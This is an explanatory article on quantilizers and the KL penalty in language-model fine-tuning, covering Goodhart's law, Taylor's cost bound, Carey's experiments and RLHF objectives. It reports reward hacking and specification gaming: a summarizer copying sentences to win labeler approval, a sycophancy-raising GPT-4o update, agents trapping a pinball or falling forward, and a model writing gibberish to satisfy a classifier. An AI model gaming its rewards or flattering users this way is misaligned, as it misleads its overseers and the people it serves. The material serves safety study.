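# Quantilizers and the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning

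## Background: imperfect goals, language models and distance between distributions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a design for a safer AI agent called a quantilizer. It picks at random among the better-scoring actions that a trusted source might take, and Taylor proved an upper limit on its expected harm. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started from. This penalty, called the KL penalty, has since become standard. The two methods look alike, which raises the question of whether the KL penalty is a form of quantilizer and whether Taylor's guarantee applies to it.

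### Goodhart's law

Quantilizers and the KL penalty both respond to the difficulty that nobody can write down everything they want from an AI system. Designers instead give the system a score to raise, the proxy reward, which only approximates what they want. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's quantilizer design, gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. Its score counts the profits but leaves out whether the trades crash the market.

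Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The general form of his remark, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Selection alone is enough to produce this effect. Each option's score can be treated as its true value plus some error. Choosing the option with the highest score selects partly for value and partly for error that raises the score, so the chosen option's true value will on average be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but a coach who expects the general trend to hold as strongly for the chosen team will be disappointed. The paper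 also gives a more extreme numerical example, in which true value has a variance of 1 and the score is 10 points too high or too low depending on a coin toss. Among ten options, the one with the highest score will have a score that is 10 points too high about 999 times in 1,000.

Here, someone who knows how the errors arise can tell that a score near 10 means a value near 0, and can easily correct for it. But the correction depends on a reliable account of the errors, and hard optimization tends to lead outside the range where anyone has observed the score and the value moving together. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart. The problem may not appear under weak optimization, so a score can pass every mild test and then fail abruptly.

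Maximizing a score can also do damage when the score is accurate about everything it measures but omits something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the proxy counts only happiness, and a limited budget requires that 2^x + 2^y not exceed 20. Suppose x and y both start at 3, for a total of 6. At first the budget has slack, so x can rise while y stays the same, and the total climbs to about 6.6. After that, raising x requires lowering y, and the proxy reaches its maximum at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the total is 4.25, well below the starting value. If x and y both start at 2, however, the same search raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Whether maximizing a proxy does harm therefore depends largely on how much the omitted features contributed beforehand.

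Optimizing a policy for a proxy reward often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. People who train language models call it overoptimization.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case of a misdirected reward. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and one of the training rewards favored its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward was also higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within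 it.

### Language models as distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one: given the tokens so far, the model gives each candidate for the next token a probability, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model writes that answer once in a hundred tries. Ziegler and colleagues state the rule for a model ρ as

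ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ | x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂),

where the upright bar reads "given". Fix the beginning of the text, say an article followed by a request for a summary, and what remains is a distribution over continuations. Asking the model a question means drawing one answer from that distribution.

A theory about agents and actions can apply to language models if each possible answer counts as an action. The base distribution (π0) is the trusted distribution over actions from which a method starts. A model that already writes sensible text can serve as the base distribution, and in fine-tuning this is the reference model.

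### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A model that predicts text well may still answer questions poorly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a three-step method for improving its answers.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied this step to the pretrained model GPT-3.

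The second step builds a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. People do not supply the numbers themselves. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent absolute ratings, so they showed labelers four answers at a time and asked for the best one; many later projects use pairs. Training adjusts the reward r until it predicts these choices. For a pair, the assumed chance that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

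exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

A lead of 1 point thus means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means winning 88%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ziegler and colleagues set it at the average score of the reference model's own answers.

In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities toward answers that score well. Both OpenAI papers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and Ziegler and colleagues ran it on two million answers. Having people judge that many would cost far too much, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives as a reason for training a reward model. The third step also applies the KL penalty, as a deduction from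 the score. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026.

The reward model is a rough proxy for the labelers' choices, learned from a limited sample, and those choices are a rough proxy for what the developers want. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four answers, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a passage and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts.

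After training on 60,000 comparisons, the summarization model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles. The researchers had instructed them to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, and the researchers suspected that some labelers checked little besides accuracy. They wrote that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior". Fitting the reward model more closely to the labels would not have helped, because the error was in the labels.

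Later systems combine several reward signals, which adds possible sources of error. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such clicks can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

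### Probability ratio and KL divergence

If hard optimization leads to actions for which the score is wrong, one remedy is to limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Measuring that distance starts with the probability ratio, which is the probability of an action under the new policy (the distribution from which the trained system draws its actions) divided by its probability under the base distribution.

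Take a fair coin as the base distribution, and bend it until heads comes up 90% of the time. Heads is now 1.8 times as likely as before and tails 0.2 times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses such ratios into one number. It is the average of the ratio's logarithm, taken over what the new policy π does:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π0(y)).

| Outcome | Base probability | New probability | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Logarithm × new probability |
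|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.161 |

The last column adds up to 0.368, so the bent coin is 0.368 nats from the fair one. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is often called "KL distance", though Lambert points out that it does not meet the formal requirements for a distance. One reason is that its value depends on which distribution is used for the averaging. Averaging over the tosses of the fair coin instead of the bent one gives 0.511 nats. The KL penalty averages over the answers of the model being trained, so the developer can estimate it easily by having that model write an answer, looking up the answer's log-probability under both models and subtracting. Averaging this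 way also makes the penalty large when the trained model often writes answers that the reference model would hardly ever write, while answers that the trained model has almost stopped giving add almost nothing.

The probability ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the log ratios add. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.1 times as likely, the whole text becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 9.5. Drift of this size is not unusual. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful continuations of about 24 tokens each, and adjusted their penalty so that the model settled at 10 nats from its reference model.

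A designer who wants to restrict drift can limit the probability ratio of every action, which is a ratio cap, or only the average logarithm of that ratio, which is the KL divergence. For the fair coin the choice makes no difference, because a cap of 1.8 and a limit of 0.368 nats both let heads reach at most 90%. For rare actions the two limits can differ greatly. If the reference model gives some disastrous answer once in a million times and the trained model gives it once in a hundred, with all other answers scaled down evenly, the ratio for that answer is 10,000. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.082 nats, less than a quarter of the coin's, because the average uses the logarithm of the ratio and gives it a weight of only 1%.

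A cap on the ratio also limits KL divergence, because KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the largest ratio. This bound follows from *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), which treats both quantities as members of one family of measures. For the coin, the KL divergence is 0.368 and the logarithm of the largest ratio is 0.588; for the disastrous answer, the figures are 0.082 and 9.21. But a limit on KL divergence does not cap the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large for an action that was rare enough to begin with.

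The average and maximum log ratios are equal when the new distribution is the old one with some outcomes removed and the rest scaled up. If the remaining outcomes held a tenth of the base distribution's probability, each becomes exactly 10 times as likely, so both quantities equal ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A quantilizer does essentially this by removing the actions that score poorly, so it caps the ratio of every action, whereas the KL penalty penalizes only the average log ratio.

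## The quantilizer: definition, guarantee and early tests

### Definition and a worked example

A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a proxy reward and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a share q of the base distribution's probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor had in mind a base distribution such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by the probability that a human takes it. The proxy reward then steers the system toward useful actions, and the base distribution keeps it close to ordinary ones.

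Suppose a language model can give four answers to a question, and q is 0.2.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | Probability under the 0.2-quantilizer | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | 3 | 0.95 | 5 |
| D | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 | 5 |

D is a bad answer that scores well only because it exploits a flaw in the proxy reward. Going down the ranking, D contributes 0.01 and C contributes 0.19, which add up to 0.20. Dividing both by 0.20 gives D a probability of 5% and C a probability of 95%. The average proxy reward rises from 1.77 under the base distribution to 3.35. A maximizer would always give D and score 10.

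The cutoff often falls partway through an action's probability. If q is 0.25, D and C cover only 0.20, so the remaining 0.05 comes from B's 0.30. The quantilizer then chooses D with probability 4%, C with 76% and B with 20%. Actions with equal scores can be ranked in any order.

At q = 1 the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have some probability under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats imitation and optimization as the two extremes of quantilization and compares them with intermediate values of q.

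### The ratio cap and the cost bound

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For discarded actions this is obvious, since their probability is zero, and actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability the actions above it leave over. That action and the ones above it hold at least q of the base probability between them, so after division by q their shares would add up to at least 1. The leftover therefore cannot exceed 1/q times the straddling action's own base probability. Writing π for the quantilizer's policy, every action a satisfies

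π(a) ≤ π0(a) / q.

This ratio cap leads directly to Taylor's limit on harm. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning the harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, provided it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a) · c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof fails if some costs are negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

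To illustrate the bound, suppose answer D does 20 points of harm and the other answers do none. The base distribution gives D one time in a hundred, so its average harm is 0.2 points.

| q | Average proxy reward | Average cost | Proxy reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 0.40 | 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| 0.1 | 3.70 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 0.01 | 10.00 | 20.00 | −10.00 |

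The average cost in each row is exactly 0.2/q, the maximum the bound allows, because only the highest-scoring answer is harmful. The last column therefore also shows the lowest value each quantilizer can achieve under any cost function whose average is 0.2 under the base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* uses the bound to set q equal to the base distribution's average error divided by the error the designer will accept. A designer who expects an average error of 0.2 and will tolerate 1 would choose q = 0.2. The paper compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is fairly safe even if nobody has inspected them.

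But the paper also objects that designers have no obvious way to estimate the average error or decide how much to accept. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. With the four answers, for example, a designer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise with every reduction in q, while the true value peaks at q = 0.2 and then falls, slowly at first and then to −10.

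### Why no policy does better under the same bound

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best policies with this kind of guarantee. Requiring the cost bound for every non-negative cost function is equivalent to requiring the ratio cap, π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q, for every action a. The cap is necessary because a cost function could put all the harm on any single action a, in which case the cost bound reduces to the cap for that action.

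The cap limits how much probability each action can receive. To get the highest average proxy reward, a policy gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is a quantilizer. Any other policy, ties aside, gives probability to some action while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, so moving probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the average. In the example, a cap of 5 allows D at most 0.05 and C at most 0.95, which add up to 1, so no policy with the same guarantee can average more than 3.35.

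The Arbital article *Mild optimization* describes quantilization as the best response to an adversary that can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad. The adversary must keep the expected harm under the status quo within a limit, but it can still attach enormous harm to a very improbable outcome. An agent that aims for a single outcome may pick one of these and lose everything, so it does better to choose at random among many good outcomes.

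This worst-case reasoning also explains why quantilizers do not cut off the upper end of the distribution, a 2023 question on LessWrong's *Quantilization* index page. Always giving answer C would score 3 and do no harm, which beats the 0.2-quantilizer's 2.35. But that policy exceeds the cap by making C about 5.26 times as likely as before, and it would do worse than the quantilizer if the harm lay in C instead of D. Taylor's theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the harm lies. A designer with good reason to think that the errors concentrate among the very highest scores should use that knowledge, and a plain quantilizer is then no longer the best choice.

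The guarantee requires random choice. A system that always takes the same action makes it 1/π0(a) times as likely as before, and Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, each action has a base probability of zero. In that case, any method that settles on one action has no limit on its expected harm. This includes methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to human demonstrations.

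The four answers show how such a weighted sum can fail. Suppose the system always gives the answer with the highest sum of proxy reward and λ times the logarithm of base probability. It gives D when λ is below about 2.3 and A when λ is larger, so no value of λ makes it choose C.

### Hidden benefits and costly ordinary actions

Taylor's bound concerns hidden harm, but a proxy reward can also leave out benefits. Carey therefore splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations. This assumption reflects the idea that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score but must then demonstrate it properly. Carey asks what each strategy can guarantee for every hidden reward that meets this condition.

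Suppose first that the hidden part never exceeds some limit b, which is zero or positive. A q-quantilizer then has an expected true reward of at least

(its expected proxy reward) − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q.

The proof applies the cost bound to b minus the hidden reward, a quantity that is never negative. With b = 0, the formula is Taylor's original guarantee. Only a quantilizer with a different q can guarantee more. A strategy that ever takes an action outside the base distribution can guarantee nothing.

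Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably. For the 0.2-quantilizer with k = 0.2, raising b from 0 to 0.5 lowers the guaranteed true reward from 2.35 to 0.35. In the worst case, A and B each have a hidden benefit of 0.5, so C and D can each have a hidden harm of 3 while the average over all four answers stays at −0.2. The quantilizer discards A and B, losing their hidden benefits, and chooses only between the harmful answers C and D. Imitation still guarantees 1.57.

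The guarantee fails if the hidden reward has no upper limit. If A had a hidden benefit of 100 and C a hidden harm of about 263, the two would cancel out under the base distribution. The 0.2-quantilizer never gives A and gives C 95% of the time, so it would lose 250 points on average, and scaling up both numbers would increase the loss without limit. Carey proved that every strategy other than exact imitation has this weakness.

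Carey also considers a case where hidden harm has a known limit but hidden benefits do not. If no action can do more than 6 points of hidden harm, the maximizer in the example is guaranteed at least 10 − 6 = 4 points. The imitator is still guaranteed 1.57, but the 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed only 3.35 − 6 = −2.65. In this setting no strategy, including quantilizing, can guarantee more than the better of pure imitation and pure optimization.

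Quantilizers are thus suited to tasks where the score captures the possible benefits and misses only harms, which may exclude many tasks. MIRI acknowledges in its account of Taylor's paper that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, leaving home a minute later can change whom a person meets, with large good and bad consequences years afterward. For the person, these may roughly cancel out. A quantilizer can make the harmful ones up to 1/q times as likely, and it isn't guaranteed to keep the beneficial ones.

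Large hidden costs are a problem even if there are no hidden benefits to lose. If the average cost of the base distribution in the example were 1 instead of 0.2, a 0.5-quantilizer could guarantee a true reward of only 0.54 and a 0.2-quantilizer only −1.65. Imitation (q = 1) would guarantee 0.77, so the best quantilizer would be one that does not optimize at all.

The cap limits good actions as well as bad ones. If people would find a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would find it at most once in ten million. Arbital similarly objects that a quantilizer will probably not achieve good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable as things stand. Taylor suggested a partial remedy called targeted-impact quantilization, which would require low impact only within a restricted domain and leave the system freer outside it.

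### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with short outputs?

A 2021 LessWrong post equates a quantilizer with an optimizer whose output has a length limit. If the two are equivalent, quantilization offers no more protection than restricting what an AI system can write, a measure the post's author thought MIRI had already found inadequate.

The argument uses random bit strings as the base distribution, with each string encoding a plan. A plan that takes n bits to write down then turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. If q is about 1 in 2ⁿ, the quantilizer samples only from plans that score at least as well as the best n-bit plan, so it does at least as well as an optimizer with n bits of output.

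The converse argument uses a fixed list of random plans that a short program can generate. About one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the quantilizer's top slice, so a top-slice plan almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Writing down its position takes only slightly more than n bits, so an optimizer with that much output can name the position and thereby carry out the plan.

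This reasoning holds for scores, but nobody has reason to trust random strings as a base distribution. Almost all random motor commands would make a household robot twitch without doing anything useful. To get useful behavior from them, a quantilizer would need a tiny q, which would make the factor 1/q in the cost bound very large.

The equivalence is much less worrying for a base distribution that imitates people. Suppose people steer the robot by joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts would succeed every time, if the score ranks successes above failures. One can still describe it as an optimizer with two bits of output, but those bits can only select among things a person might have done with the joystick. The objection therefore rules out quantilizers with an untrustworthy base distribution and leaves open where a trustworthy one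 would come from.

### Why a quantilizer need not build a maximizer

Taylor intended quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post, argues that satisficing may not restrain an agent that can modify itself. A maximizer produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, so a satisficer can reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. This is also the easier way if the modification is simple and the alternative is a complicated plan.

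In the comments below the post, readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximizer. The reply was that it has no reason to refrain either, since it is indifferent between all actions that reach the threshold. One reader also described a game show in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. The agent wants an expected 9 paperclips, and the game starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9 and gets 10 if it refuses. A satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so it expects only 8.5. If it became a maximizer before the toss, it would refuse the 9, which would raise its expectation to 9 and meet its threshold.

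Capping the utility function does not solve the problem either. Arbital describes an agent that gains one point if at least one car is pink and nothing for more pink cars. This agent still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and may use vast resources to get it. Accepting any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success would allow modest plans, but it would still allow extreme ones.

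A quantilizer must keep its choices within the ratio cap as well as reach a threshold. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to get a high score, but if the base distribution gives that action a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer will take it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. Taylor therefore thinks that quantilizers can escape the objection to satisficers. This argument depends on the base distribution, because if the humans it describes were engineers who regularly ran powerful optimizers, the quantilizer could run them often too.

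*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is compatible with Taylor's argument, which limits how often a quantilizer creates a maximizer but does not show that it has a motive to make its successors quantilizers. If people in the base distribution often write software that picks the best-scoring option, the quantilizer may write such software too, and the ratio cap does not apply to what the software then chooses. The bound still holds because any resulting harm counts as part of the cost of writing the software, but the base distribution's average cost may already be high.

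### Carey's three test environments

LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey nevertheless built approximate quantilizers for three simple games. Each game is a version of an existing test environment with a proxy reward that differs from the true reward.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
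|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

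Carey played Mountain Car by hand to produce the demonstrations. Carey and a student volunteer produced the demonstrations for Hopper, a simulated robot with three joints, in about four hours. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. In the Hopper demonstrations, leaning forward correlated with good performance, so lean was a reasonable proxy for performance until a system optimized it.

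To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network on them to predict the player's action in each situation. Carey reported results for q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. The imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and the optimizer was a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy reward. Carey selected whole games rather than single moves. This matters because the factors of 1/q can multiply when a system quantilizes each move separately.

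In all three environments, the optimizer obtained a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers outperformed it. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator, so their advantage over the optimizer came from the human demonstrations, and selecting the highest-scoring demonstrations did not add to it.

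These results do not match the theory well. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden reward is a penalty and can never be positive. Yet quantilizers did best in Hopper, where the hidden reward has no upper limit. Lowering q clearly raised the proxy reward in the other two environments, but not in Video Pinball.

Carey writes that practice may depart from theory because the designer has only a sample of demonstrations, not the base distribution, and because the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's policy. Both problems get worse as q shrinks. The top 1% is only about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on four demonstrations may make moves that no human player made, and the ratio cap does not cover those. The experiments are thus better evidence about learning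 from a few selected demonstrations than about Taylor's theorem, which holds for an exact quantilizer.

Carey concluded that quantilization may be useful in practice well beyond the cases where it has a guarantee, for example when the proxy reward is close to the true one. Carey reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch had already rediscovered the method in 2017, independently of Taylor, as a way of planning with a learned model of the world. They used the model's predicted performance for a plan as the proxy reward, and did not analyze in much detail why the method worked.

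## Where the KL penalty came from

The mathematics of the KL penalty is older than the quantilizer. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying close to a given policy, called the prior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL control to neural networks that write sequences. They cite work by Emanuel Todorov from 2007 and by Hilbert Kappen and colleagues from 2012.

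### KL control

For a prior p and a new policy q, Jaques and colleagues state the objective as

(expected reward under q) / c − KL(q, p).

Multiplying by c gives the expected reward minus c times the KL divergence, so c plays the role that β plays in language-model training.

One attraction of this objective is that it simplifies the mathematics. In an ordinary control problem, the value of a situation depends on the best action available there, so computing it means taking a maximum at every step. With the KL term, let V(s) be the highest value of the objective that the agent can reach from situation s, and let z(s) be exp(V(s)). When each action a leads to a definite next situation s′, as it does in writing, the equations in *Sequence Tutor* reduce to

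z(s) = Σ p(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / c) · z(s′).

Each z is now a weighted sum of later ones. These equations are linear and much easier to solve, hence the title of Todorov's paper, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*.

Some earlier methods used the prior for purposes other than modeling good behavior. In one that Jaques and colleagues built on, the prior was the agent's own policy from the previous round of training, which kept each update small. In another, it was a uniform choice among all actions, which countered a tendency to overestimate rewards. Jaques and colleagues instead used a fixed copy of a network trained on human-made data. This brought KL control much closer to Taylor's trusted base distribution.

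### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

In the first experiment in *Sequence Tutor*, which concerned melodies, the researchers trained a small network on 30,000 songs and then trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. They wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted" and that data alone can be biased, so they wanted a method that didn't rely fully on either.

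In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. After the further training, at most 0.03% did, and listeners significantly preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the music rules without the prior drifted much further from the original network. On average, its notes were about as probable under the original network as notes picked at random from the 38 options.

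In the second experiment, the network generated molecules as strings of characters, and the reward was higher for molecules that were valid, easy to make and similar to known drugs. The network could exploit this reward by writing "N" over and over or by producing long chains of carbon, so the researchers added penalties for very short strings and long carbon chains. Even then, the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the network favored simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Carbon was already very probable under the prior, so staying close to it did little to discourage such molecules. A quantilizer has the same weakness when its base distribution often produces bad actions.

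*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots that learned from a fixed collection of 14,232 exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. Because reward estimates are noisy, a system that picks the word with the highest estimated reward tends to pick words whose reward it has overestimated, and it cannot correct the error without trying them. The KL penalty kept the chatbots close to realistic language, for which they were more likely to have data.

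The rewards in this study included positive sentiment in the user's replies, longer conversations, the number of times a user typed "ha", and questions asked by the chatbot. Without the penalty, one chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters scored chatbots on five seven-point scales, and the totals were 13.98 to 14.67 with the penalty and 10.58 to 11.91 without it.

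The chatbots with KL control did not receive better quality ratings than the model they started from, although users showed more signs of enjoyment when talking to them. Carey's quantilizers had a similar result in two of three games, beating the optimizer but not the imitator. In both cases, staying close to human behavior kept quality from falling, but optimizing the proxy reward did not clearly raise it.

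### The training objective for language models

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from both Jaques papers and combined it with a large pretrained language model and a reward model that had learned from human choices. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximizes the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π0(y | x)).

Averaged over answers from the trained model π, the second term equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model π0.

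Since log ratios add up over tokens, a training program can apply the deduction token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the penalty this way. The reward model's score applies to the whole answer and is given only at the end. The example below uses three tokens and β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose for the main results of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

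| Token | Probability under reference model | Probability under trained model | Log ratio | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.916 | 0.046 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.223 | −0.011 |

The whole answer is 2.4 times as likely as before, and the total deduction is 0.044. The third token slightly reduces the deduction because the trained model gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. An individual answer can have a negative penalty for the same reason, but the average penalty over all the model's answers cannot be negative.

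The example also shows how mild the penalty can be for a single answer. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward offsets a log ratio of 20, meaning the answer has become about 485 million times as likely. A quantilizer's ratio cap would rule out such an increase, whatever the reward, unless q were extremely small.

### A controller for β

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target and let a controller adjust β during training. The controller first computes the relative error,

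e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL,

and limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

Suppose the target KL is 10 nats. If the KL is 15 nats, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the KL is 9 nats, the error is −0.1, and β falls by 1%. No single step changes β by more than 2%, but 35 consecutive 2% increases would double it.

The researchers set such a target for both style models, 10 nats for cheerful writing and 6 for vividly descriptive writing. They kept β fixed for summaries, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Using the controller lets the designer choose the amount of drift rather than how heavily to penalize it. This is more like choosing q for a quantilizer, though the target limits only an average.

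### Three reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the writing tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic.

Entropy measures how varied a model's answers are, so an entropy bonus discourages the model from giving the same answer every time. The KL penalty contains such a bonus because

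−KL(π, π0) = (entropy of π) + (average of ln π0(y) over answers from π).

The second part rewards answers that are probable under the reference model. An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows that this part is essential. They trained a model to continue passages from books, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. Without the KL penalty, the model continued different passages with nearly the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When they added an entropy bonus instead, the gibberish became more varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

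Both models had an average score of about 8, which corresponds to the classifier giving their text a 99.97% probability of being positive. The published samples cover only three passages, but all of them are unreadable. The classifier was trained to tell good reviews from bad ones, not to recognize text that wasn't a review or even English prose.

The third purpose gives the reference model a larger role than preventing errors. For the writing tasks, the researchers asked people to judge whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and relied on the KL penalty to make the continuation fit the passage. The reference model supplied a requirement that the reward left out. Human demonstrations have a similar role in Carey's analysis of quantilizers.

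But staying close to natural language does not make text harmless, as a programming error showed. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, training pushed the model toward bad ratings while keeping its text close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

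### The purpose closest to Taylor's

Of the three purposes, keeping the model where the reward model is valid is closest to Taylor's. In both designs, a proxy reward may fail on unusual outputs, so the system stays near a distribution where there is less reason to expect failure. MIRI also stresses that quantilization depends strongly on how the designer specifies the base distribution.

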